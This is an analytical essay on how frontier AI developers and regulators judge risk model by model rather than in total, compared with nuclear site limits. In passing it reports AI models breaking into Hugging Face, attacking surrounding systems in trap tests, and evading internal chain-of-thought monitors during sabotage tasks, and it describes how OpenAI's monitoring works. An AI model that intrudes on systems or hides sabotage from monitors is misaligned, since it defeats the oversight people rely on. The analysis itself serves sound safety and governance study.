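OpenAI may also relax its safeguard requirements for a kind of ability if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a system with High or Critical ability of that kind and without comparable safeguards. It must judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm," and it must announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim.

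The reasoning resembles Anthropic's argument from marginal risk. If attackers can get the same help from an unguarded rival, OpenAI's refusals protect few people. The third condition prevents a complete race to the bottom, since the company with the weakest safeguards has no weaker rival to cite. But it still allows large reductions. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of attempts at misuse and a careless rival's block half. OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be more protective. Only the first condition would prevent this, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met that condition.

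### A second framework for legal duties

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, which covers its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and that the new document applies relevant parts of it to those duties.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. It sets a much lower bar for severity, which includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. For cyber and biological risks, OpenAI sorts models into three tiers, and the top two closely match High and Critical. OpenAI has no such tiers for manipulation yet because it thinks monitoring after release works better than testing before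 it.

OpenAI writes that it estimates the probability and severity of harm for three of the four kinds of risk, all except manipulation. These estimates could in principle be combined into a total, but OpenAI names no acceptable probability to compare them with. The words "single incident" would also exclude harm that adds up across many smaller incidents. If 200 deployments each caused a separate loss of $10 million, the damage would total $2 billion, but no incident would come close to the threshold.

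The document does address growing use, at least for models under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI still reports on each model separately, but it commits to revising a report, as appropriate, if it has reasonable grounds to think its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. It gives the example of a model whose use, or integration into OpenAI's systems, materially increases risk. This goes further than Anthropic's policy, in which heavier use triggers nothing between regular reports. Every six months, OpenAI also reviews whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it will not consider an update necessary unless the model's abilities have materially changed.

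### Astra reaches the top threshold

On August 6, 2026, OpenAI's staff concluded from several days of tests and expert assessments that they could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. The company announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model at the time, no higher than High for cyber. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described Astra's delay as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

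Version 2 of the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model with Critical cyber ability until the company has specified safeguards and security standards for that level. It gives examples of safeguards only for High models. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it had not done so.

OpenAI introduced stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, and paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as what the framework requires. That description is fair if the new controls count as the missing standard, but in that case OpenAI wrote the standard when the model already existed and then judged for itself which work met it.

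### What OpenAI slowed down

OpenAI had other reasons for caution that summer besides Astra. It was still dealing with the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra had played no part. It had also paused internal access to another model, trained for long tasks, after failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

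The restrictions therefore came in layers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) and *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) describe what each restriction covered. Several concern reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

| What OpenAI restricted | What it covered | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Work below the new security standard | Astra, with the same standard for other cyber-related work | many tasks still on hold on August 18 |
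| Reinforcement learning | the latest models meant for release, including some Astra training | two weeks |
| The largest planned training run | future versions of Astra | restarted on August 28 |
| Training and tests with tools, unless monitored | every model at Sol's level or above | no end date given |
| Advanced cyber functions | Astra | a small group of testers at first |

The response to Astra's rating was thus mostly limited to Astra, while the Hugging Face break-in led to controls on other models as well. In August OpenAI gave both events as reasons for the wider slowdown, and in September it linked the two-week pause to the break-in. Smaller training runs continued under stricter controls, and in these announcements OpenAI did not withdraw any model that customers were already using.

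The monitoring rule comes closest to a limit that covers more than one model. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity for every token (piece of text) it produces, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

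OpenAI had not been running this kind of monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. A basic weakness of tying safeguards to a model's rating is that an underrated model gets too few of them. The new rule helps by covering every model above a certain level, so OpenAI no longer has to recognize in advance which of them is dangerous. But it still has to judge correctly whether a model is at Sol's level.

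### The decision to release

On September 1 OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached Critical. In tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a working attack that took control of the computer running it. OpenAI also judged that its safeguards now sufficiently minimized the risk, and it released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

On a set of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol. Out of 1,000 such requests, that leaves 85 for the other safeguards to catch, compared with 410 before. If the number of attempts rose nearly fivefold, the other safeguards would have as many to catch as they did with Sol.

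OpenAI also based a test on the Hugging Face incident, with traps for models that attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol triggered the traps in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. The difference is large, but a modest number of tests without a failure can't establish that the failure rate is very low. If there were 300 tests, for instance, a model that triggered the traps 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. Anthropic's three intrusions occurred at a rate of one in 47,000 runs.

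However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought, the working text that the monitors read. It could sometimes carry out certain sabotage tasks without the internal monitors noticing, though OpenAI stresses that it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra otherwise broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI released Astra with monitoring on all customer use that involves tools.

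The people who decided also had a commercial reason to go ahead. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI considers sales of AI for cyber defence critical to its income and one of the main priorities of its new chief revenue officer. This doesn't show that the decision was wrong, and OpenAI had delayed the model at some cost and withheld the model's strongest cyber functions from most customers. But without a number for the acceptable risk, outsiders can't tell how much expected revenue influenced the level of risk OpenAI accepted.

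OpenAI soon used Astra in another product, always-on agents called "dots." On September 29, it added an appendix about them to Astra's system card, the model's public safety record (OpenAI (2026)). OpenAI had observed in July that persistence gives models more opportunities to take unwanted actions. An always-on agent has many more of these opportunities than a chatbot running on the same model.

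OpenAI has since moved towards reviewing training as well as release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run at the frontier. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" for now. In November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess OpenAI's alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. A safety case for each run would catch dangers earlier, but it would add another separate approval without measuring the company's total risk.

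### How Google approves a model

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, took its current form in April 2026. Google sets *critical capability levels*, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 added *tracked capability levels*, which are lower and aim at harm that is significant but not severe. The levels cover four areas:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
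- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
- AI research and misalignment

Only the first and last areas have tracked levels so far. The tracked level for misalignment applies when a model understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

Google first assesses *inherent risk*, the risk before safeguards, by testing how close a model is to each level. For critical levels it also sets earlier alert thresholds, so that a model is less likely to cross a level between assessments. If the model has reached no level, Google deems its risk acceptable and does no further calculation. If it has reached one, staff add safeguards and assess the residual risk. They may consider how well the safeguards work, how widely Google will release the model, how often people have misused similar models, and what other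 companies' models can already do.

Google calls the last step the *risk acceptance determination*. An "appropriate governance function," which the framework does not specify, must find the residual risk acceptable before Google releases the model. Like OpenAI, Google does not define acceptable risk with a number. A model at a critical level also needs a safety case, while a model at a tracked level needs only the residual risk assessment.

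Google applies this review to internal use only when a model has reached a level for AI research or misalignment and the deployment is "high-risk", such as using the model to automate AI research or to build the company's security systems. Whether a deployment is high-risk depends on what employees do with the model, regardless of how many use it. For misuse risks such as hacking, Google requires safeguards on use only for external release, because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to manage the risk from its own staff.

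Astra shows where the two policies differ. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards as soon as a model reaches Critical, even if the company never plans to release it. If a Google model reached the critical level for cyberattacks, Google would have to protect it adequately against theft during development, but would only have to apply safeguards to its use from external release. If the model could also get around oversight, it would reach the tracked level for misalignment, and Google would have to review its high-risk internal uses.

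If another company's public model has similar abilities and weaker safeguards, Google may also count that as a reason to consider the added risk of its own release low. This comparison is part of an ordinary assessment, so Google doesn't need the rigorous confirmation or public announcement that OpenAI's clause requires before OpenAI lowers its safeguards.

### Google's model launches and product launches

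Google uses its framework to decide whether to release a model. It runs the full test of dangerous abilities before the first external release of a new frontier model, and repeats the test for a later version if the model has become materially more capable and the change could undermine the reasons for accepting its risk. A new product that runs on an unchanged model can therefore add risk without triggering another test.

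Google handles other risks from its products through its wider responsibility and safety practices, which are based on its AI Principles. It also describes internal legal, compliance and safety reviews, with procedures for escalating a concern. This division of labour is sensible, since the people who test whether a model can help build a weapon don't need to repeat that work each time Google puts the model into another application.

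This approach leaves a gap between the model review and the product reviews. Suppose Google clears a model that falls just below every level, and 50 product teams then build on it. The model's risk is acceptable under the framework whether it has one product or 50, because the test doesn't consider the number of products. Reviewers could also find each product harmless on its own. If the model had reached a level, Google could consider the scope of its release, but only as one factor in a judgement about that model.

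### What neither company adds up

Both companies consider risks beyond the model under review, but none of these three frameworks contains a rule for adding up risk across models, products or years.

When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges residual risk, it has to consider the baseline risk from other companies' deployments, but it doesn't have to consider what OpenAI already runs. Google asks whether it has reduced the increase in the likelihood of harm "from the proposed deployment" to an acceptable level. Its framework doesn't require anyone to add up these increases across deployments.

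Both companies have a partial defence against risk that grows gradually from one release to the next. OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Google measures the added harm from misuse against a world without generative AI. Because these baselines are fixed, a model can't pass just because it is only slightly more capable than the last one. But this protection applies only to the capability thresholds. When the companies judge residual risk, they compare with what other developers currently offer, which changes over time.

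Shared safeguards are another reason to assess models together. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few safeguards beyond those already used in earlier ones. That saves work and lets the company test one set of defences thoroughly, but it also creates a common cause of failure. If somebody finds a way past a filter that protects five models, all five lose that protection at once, even though five Safeguards Reports may each have counted the filter as a working defence. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra's customers also parallels its internal system, so a weakness in one could well exist in the other.

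Google recognizes a similar problem in AI research, where it expects any acceleration to come from systems of models built into its workflows rather than from one model. Yet it defines its critical level for acceleration by whether *a model* has been the means of speeding up progress. If five models together doubled the pace but none did so alone, staff would have to decide which of them had reached the level.

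### The case for judging each model separately

The people who review a single model can know it well, because they can see its test results, study how it might cause harm and try to break its safeguards. A company-wide total depends on many such reviews and can't be much more reliable than they are. If OpenAI can't put a defensible number on Astra's residual risk, it can't get a defensible total by adding the equally uncertain risks of its other models.

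A threshold for a single model is also easier to check than a total. Tests can show whether Astra can find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser, and outside experts can repeat them. Outsiders can also compare OpenAI's conduct with its written instruction to halt development, and see that it continued some of the work. But they can't check in the same way whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, which is the other half of the decision.

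Speed may be the best argument for approving models one at a time. OpenAI announced restrictions on Astra the day after its staff concluded that they could not rule out Critical ability. They did not have to prove that the model was dangerous or agree on how much it added to the company's total risk. Under a ceiling of, say, 1% a year, those who wanted to continue could have argued that Astra added only 0.1 percentage points, while those who wanted to stop could have argued that it added five. There was too little data to settle the matter quickly.

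Separate limits also prevent a company from trading risk between models. Under an organization-wide ceiling, a company could make its older products safer and use the room it gained for a dangerous new model. That may be a good trade if the risk estimates are right, but if they are wrong, the company has exchanged a small, familiar risk for a large one it doesn't understand. Under OpenAI's framework, making Sol safer doesn't raise the limit on Astra's risk, and Astra still needs adequate safeguards of its own.

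## European and Californian rules: which risks must be counted together

OpenAI wrote its second framework to comply with the EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53. The European rules require a developer to judge the overall risk of each model as well as each separate danger. California's law covers only disasters that happen in a single incident. Neither requires a company to add up the risk from everything it runs.

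### What the EU Code requires

The AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risk*, large-scale harm that arises from these models' special abilities and can spread through the products built on them. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to do this. The experts who led the drafting of its safety and security chapter assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have the same legal duties. The Commission also draws on the Code when it assesses the alternative measures these companies use, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*.

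A company that signs the EU's code of practice must examine at least four dangers for each model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It estimates the probability and severity of each, though it may use a word such as "moderate" instead of a number. It then compares the model with *risk tiers* it defined in advance. The tiers must be measurable and describe the model's capabilities. They may also include risk estimates, which can be added up, but a company can comply with capability thresholds alone.

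For each of these dangers, the company needs at least one tier that the model has not reached. Astra may have reached every cyber tier in OpenAI's second framework, since it has reached Critical, which closely matches the highest of them. Unless OpenAI has added a higher tier, the Code seems to require one.

The company must also leave a *safety margin* in case the danger grows after the assessment, the tests missed some of the model's abilities, or people get around the safeguards. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't specify its size. OpenAI leaves a margin without using a number when it treats a model as past a threshold because it can't rule out that the model has crossed it.

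The company may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it doesn't, or can foresee that it soon won't, it must add safeguards and assess the model again before proceeding. It must also restrict, withhold or recall the model as necessary.

### An overall judgement for each model

The Code requires a company to decide whether each risk is acceptable and whether "the overall systemic risk" is acceptable, and to describe and justify its method for both decisions. A company therefore can't comply just by showing that each of the four dangers is below its own tier.

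The Code does not define overall systemic risk or give a formula for it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for companies, notes that they may choose the method but must have one. It lists several possible starting points. One is a tolerance, such as "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. This covers many routes to one kind of disaster, but other kinds need their own limits. Another starting point is to multiply each risk's likelihood by its impact to get an expected harm, which a company can add across all four dangers if it measures them in the same unit.

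Safety margins on the separate risks can't replace this judgement. Suppose a company accepts a 2% yearly chance of each of the four dangers and knows that its estimates may be four times too low. It therefore allows no estimate above 0.5%, so the four estimates add up to at most 2%. If every estimate is 0.5% and four times too low, each danger has a 2% chance and the total is about 8%. Each risk is still within its 2% limit, but the company has to decide whether a total of 8% is acceptable.

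In a risk assessment under the Code, "model" covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones and those in wide use. METR quotes Commission guidelines under which everything a company develops from one large pre-training run, the long first stage of training, belongs to the same model. The Code also lists the number of users as a possible source of risk, and a company must update its report if a material change in use undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. A company with 200 products running on versions of one model should therefore consider their systemic risks together. Google's own framework doesn't require this for a model below every threshold.

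### No total across models

The Code contains no rule for adding up the risks of several models. A company that trains five models from scratch must make an overall judgement about each one, but not about all five together. If it makes five products from one pre-training run, it needs only one overall judgement. The grouping depends on how the company trained its products, which may have little to do with how much harm they could do together. By contrast, nuclear rules that set a limit for a whole site cover every reactor on it.

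Some provisions do address links between models. A company may write one report for several models if it can't explain one without the others. It must also describe how it uses a model to develop or oversee other models, and the Code lists interactions between AI systems as a possible source of risk. These provisions help when models affect one another, but not when the risks of unrelated models add up.

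Another provision could make it easier for risk to accumulate, because it lets a company skip outside evaluation of a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model the company has already assessed. A model qualifies if it scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, brings no materially different ways to cause harm, and gives no other reason to think it is materially riskier. This is reasonable for one model, since testing it again would probably reveal little. But a company that releases ten such models compares each only with the reference model. If each attracts its own users, total exposure could grow tenfold even though every model qualifies.

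### Who sets the criteria and who enforces them

Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that companies must do so in advance, which prevents them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. But a company may update its framework later without approval from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It must record its reasons and show the office the new version within five business days. The company's report to the office on a model is also normally due only by the time of release, so the office doesn't decide beforehand whether the risk is acceptable.

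Under the Code, at least one executive within the company monitors the risks and doesn't run research or products. A board committee or another independent body oversees the process. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) advises companies on assigning these roles. A chief risk officer would be well placed to estimate the company's total risk, but the Code doesn't require this estimate.

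The legal duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026 (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk AI systems, but not these duties. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission can also evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September, a spokesman said the Commission could even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

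The AI Office has strong powers but a small staff. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people in July. The Code's drafters had called for 100 in the office's safety unit. The office also has no common limit to enforce. Martino Lena (2026) objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the office has little power over the definitions it enforces and can't easily compare them.

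The AI Office receives reports from all the companies that sign, so it could in principle add up risks across models and companies. However, GovAI finds that companies' evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and formats differ. Adding up their results would therefore mean little.

### What California counts as a catastrophe

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

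- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A risk tolerance needs both a severity and a probability, but this definition specifies only a severity, since the law attaches no number to "material". SB 53 also doesn't set a level of risk at which a developer must stop. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains its thresholds and safeguards. When it deploys a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

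The reports on internal use could come closest to covering a whole company. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries can cover unreleased models like Anthropic's Model 2. A developer may assess all its models together, but the law also allows it to assess each one separately. The public can't check which it did, because the summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests.

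### One large theft and a thousand small ones

Suppose an AI agent, acting without human oversight, breaks into a payment network and steals $1.1 billion in one attack. The risk of such an attack counts under SB 53 if it is foreseeable and material. If agents running on the same model instead steal $2 million from each of 1,000 businesses, in separate attacks over a year, the total loss is $2 billion. None of these thefts counts, because each is far below $1 billion. Similarly, 1,000 attacks that each kill one person are all below the threshold, although a single attack that kills 51 people is above it.

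The gap can be even larger in expected harm. If the large theft has a 0.1% chance of happening in a year, its expected cost is $1.1 million. If the small thefts are almost certain, their expected cost is nearly $2 billion, about 1,800 times as much. The developer must assess the risk of the large theft but not of the small ones.

SB 53 doesn't define where one incident ends and the next begins. If the 1,000 thefts all exploited one flaw on the same night, a lawyer could argue that they were a single incident. An earlier draft would have made that argument easier because it covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", though it required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Legislators halved the casualty figure and dropped "scheme, or course of conduct", so the final law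 covers smaller disasters but makes it harder to count a series of linked harms. It can still cover 200 projects that fail at once from a common cause, but not 200 independent failures.

The condition sensibly keeps the casualty threshold limited to disasters. SB 53 focuses on catastrophes, not on concerns such as misinformation or privacy, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. Without the condition, whether a model crossed the threshold would depend mostly on how many people use it. If 500 million people use a model and it contributes to a serious injury for one in 5 million of them each year, the total is 100 people, twice the threshold.

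Judging each disaster separately also makes the duty more definite. A developer can list possible disasters and ask whether each could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. To add up separate harms, it would have to choose a period, find out about every case and decide how much the model contributed to each.

The drawback is that nobody has to estimate the total harm. Each of the 1,000 businesses may complain or sue, but SB 53 doesn't require the developer to assess beforehand whether its model could cause $2 billion in small thefts. The law's incident reports help a little. Developers must report any loss of control that injures even one person, normally within 15 days, and starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report that aggregates such incidents. But these reports count harms only after they happen, and they leave out many that cause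 only financial loss.

The condition may also be hard to change, because SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend annual updates to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but does not require this for the definition of catastrophic risk.

### The unit in each law

Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes the framework that SB 53 requires as "enterprise-wide". The framework covers all of a developer's frontier models, but the law measures catastrophic risk per incident. The EU Code also requires one framework per company, but it measures risk separately for each model.

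| Source of risk | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Several versions of one model | one assessment of their combined risk | combined only within a single incident |
| Different dangers from one model | overall judgement required | no overall judgement required |
| Many small harms from one model | can count if systemic | do not count |
| Several models from one company | no total required | no total required |

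The 1,000 thefts could therefore count in Europe, where a systemic risk does not have to come from a single incident and the Code mentions the scaling of cyberattacks. But if the agents ran on five separately trained models, with 200 thefts each, the company would make five assessments, each covering about $400 million of losses. Neither law would require anyone to calculate the $2 billion total.

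## Nuclear sites: limits per reactor and limits for the whole site

Britain's nuclear regulator has numerical limits for a single accident, for one facility and for a whole site, and it judges operators' safety cases against all of them. In many countries, though, the customary limits apply to one reactor at a time. The 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan showed that such limits can leave out the risk of several reactors failing together.

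### What a limit per reactor counts

Engineers estimate a reactor's risk with a *probabilistic safety assessment*. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or the loss of outside power, and estimate how often each occurs. Then they work out how likely the safety systems are to fail one after another. Suppose a reactor loses outside power once in ten years, its backup generators then fail one time in 1,000, and its remaining cooling fails one time in 100. The core would melt this way once in a million years. Engineers add this to the frequencies of all the other ways to get the total frequency of core damage. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's explainer *Probabilistic safety assessment* calls this a Level 1 assessment. A Level 2 assessment also estimates how well the containment would hold and how much radioactive material could escape.

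By convention, an operating reactor should suffer severe core damage no more than once in 10,000 years, and a large release of radioactive material no more than once in 100,000 years. Designers of new reactors usually aim for frequencies ten times lower.

These limits are per reactor-year, so they stay the same however many reactors a site has. If a site has six reactors, each exactly at the limit, core damage would occur there about once in 1,700 years on average, and all six would pass. Each assessment may well include earthquakes and floods that would hit the whole site, but it counts only the damage to one reactor. If the six share power lines, staff and a coastline, six separate results can't show how often several reactors would be damaged at once.

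### Three meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and less than an hour later a tsunami flooded most of its emergency generators. Three of the six reactors had been running, and all three cores melted within days from this common cause. If the failures had been independent, and each reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, all three would melt in the same year about once in a trillion years.

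The accident at each reactor also made the others harder to manage. An explosion at Unit 1 damaged cables and hoses that workers were laying to save Unit 2. Hydrogen from Unit 3 reached the building of Unit 4 and exploded there, although Unit 4's reactor contained no fuel. Shared equipment can also help. An air-cooled generator at Unit 6 survived the flood and supplied Unit 5 as well. But someone assessing a single reactor can easily count on a neighbouring reactor's generator or crew without checking whether that reactor would need them at the same time.

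### The UK's nine targets

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) publishes the principles its inspectors use to judge safety cases. After Fukushima, the chief inspector found no significant gaps in them but recommended a review, which led to ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014). Emergency plans for sites with several facilities should now cover accidents that affect more than one facility and long emergencies with little outside help.

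The principles contain nine numerical targets, each with two levels. ONR expects new facilities to meet at least the *basic safety level*. The stricter level, the *basic safety objective*, reflects modern standards, and inspectors need not ask for improvements beyond it. Some targets limit radiation doses, measured in millisieverts (mSv). For a member of the public, ONR equates a dose of 1 mSv with a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying from it.

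| Target | What it limits | Unit | Basic safety level | Basic safety objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yearly dose to a radiation worker in normal operation | one worker | 20 mSv (legal limit) | 1 mSv |
| 2 | average yearly dose to radiation workers | a group of workers | 10 mSv | 0.5 mSv |
| 3 | yearly dose to a person off the site in normal operation | whole site | 1 mSv (legal limit) | 0.02 mSv |
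| 4 | dose off the site from a fault the design must withstand | single fault | 1 to 100 mSv, higher for rarer faults | 0.01 mSv |
| 5 | chance of death from accidents, person on the site | whole site | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| 6 | accident that could give a person on the site over 2,000 mSv | single accident | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| 7 | chance of death from accidents, person off the site | whole site | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
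| 8 | all accidents that could give a person off the site over 1,000 mSv | one facility | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| 9 | accidents that kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually | whole site | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |

Only the two figures marked as legal limits are legally binding. Targets 6 and 8 also have lower steps, which allow smaller doses more often. ONR doesn't require a detailed calculation for every target, but a safety case must contain enough for an inspector to judge whether the facility is likely to meet each one.

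### How many facilities fit on a site

A facility that meets Target 8 can still be part of a site that fails Target 7. Target 8 allows accidents with doses of up to 1 mSv once a year, up to 10 mSv once in ten years, and so on, with each step ten times the dose and a tenth as often. At the top of each of the four lower steps, the yearly risk of death is therefore the same, 1 in 20,000. The highest step, above 1,000 mSv, adds 1 in 10,000, because ONR assumes that such a dose kills. The total is

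4 × 0.00005 + 0.0001 = 0.0003

or 3 in 10,000 a year for someone who is always downwind. The wind usually blows elsewhere, and after allowing for this ONR gives the risk to a neighbour as about 1 in 100,000 in one passage and 2 in 100,000 in another. The basic safety level for the whole site is 1 in 10,000, so it has room for five to ten facilities at their own limit. With 20 such facilities, the sum would be two to four times too high. That is a worst case, since it assumes that all 20 pose their highest risk to the same person.

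Operators often deal with this by giving each facility a risk budget, called a *risk quota*. ONR tells inspectors to compare the sum of the quotas with the site target. The operator can divide the total as it chooses, so an old waste store that would be expensive to improve can receive a larger share than a new building.

In practice, inspectors mostly use the facility target because, according to ONR, most safety cases hardly change the site's overall risk. ONR asks for a new site total only when a facility's risk rises significantly or the operator adds a major new risk. This avoids a lot of repeated work, but a series of small increases could pass without anyone recalculating the total. Periodic safety reviews give the operator and ONR another chance to notice these increases.

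A site can reach its Target 9 limit much sooner. Target 8 allows one facility a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident with doses above 1,000 mSv off the site. If every such accident killed at least 100 people, that facility alone would put the site at ten times its Target 9 level. Most British reactors also have to share their site's allowance with another reactor. The UK government's *10th CNS UK national report* lists nine operating reactors, eight of them in pairs at four sites. Dividing the allowance equally would give each reactor in a pair 1 in 200,000 per year, before counting anything else on the site.

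The definition of a site also matters, because ONR treats everything under one operator's control as a single source of radiation. For normal operation, the recommended dose to the public from each source is below 0.3 mSv a year, so that a person living near three sites would still be below the legal limit of 1 mSv. Target 7 is not divided between operators in this way. Someone who lives between two sites could face a 1 in 10,000 risk from each, and both sites would meet the target.

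### Reducing risk further than the numbers require

British law requires operators to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", even when they already meet a target. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* ("as low as reasonably practicable") explains how inspectors apply this. They ask what more the operator could do and why it shouldn't do it. The operator may refuse a safety measure only if the money, time or trouble it would take is *grossly disproportionate* to the reduction in risk, a test that comes from a 1949 court case about a coal mine.

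In an invented example, a new pump would halve a 1 in 50,000 yearly chance of an accident that would do £10 billion of harm, including deaths and clean-up. The pump would prevent £100,000 of expected harm a year, or £2 million over 20 years. An ordinary investor would pay up to £2 million for it. The law requires an operator to pay more if necessary, but doesn't fix how much more. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, John Locke, a former head of the UK's Health and Safety Executive, suggested a factor of about two for low risks to the public and about ten for higher ones. Under those factors, the operator would have to buy the pump at any price up to about £4 million if the risk was low, or about £20 million if it was higher.

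ONR treats such calculations only as supporting evidence and first asks whether the operator has followed established good practice. It doesn't consider whether the operator can afford the measure. Inspectors will normally stop asking for improvements once the risk is below the basic safety objective, but an operator that could cheaply reduce the risk further still has a duty to do so.

The site targets are necessary because the test compares the cost and benefit of one measure at a time and doesn't cap the remaining risk. An operator could install every reasonable safeguard at 20 facilities and still have a total risk that ONR considers unacceptable. But a numerical ceiling alone gives an operator already below it no reason to reduce risk further, even by buying a cheap pump.

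A site above the basic safety level doesn't automatically have to shut down. The level has no legal force unless it is also a legal dose limit, but ONR considers enforcement when a site exceeds it. The draft revision of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) allows an older installation to continue above the level only if nothing more is reasonably practicable in the short term and it has a clear plan to reduce the risk as soon as it reasonably can. Otherwise, inspectors should consider shutting down the facility or restricting its work. This discretion makes the ceiling less strict than it looks in a table, but an immediate shutdown may itself be dangerous if, for example, old waste still needs active care.

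### Changing the estimate or the target

Operators produce the risk estimates, so ONR warns inspectors not to be drawn into arguments over refining data just to get a facility under a target. If a facility only just meets the target, inspectors should take a pessimistic view of the estimate. An operator also can't justify a month of high risk solely because the average over the year is low.

ONR controls the targets and has loosened at least one. It originally intended Target 6 to limit the combined frequency of all accidents at a facility within a given dose range. It later decided that this would be unduly onerous, almost ten times as demanding as its other guidance, and applied the same figures to each accident separately. A facility with ten possible accidents in a dose range, each at the limit, can therefore have ten times the total frequency that ONR first intended to allow. The change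 is less worrying because Target 5 still limits the combined risk to each person on the site.

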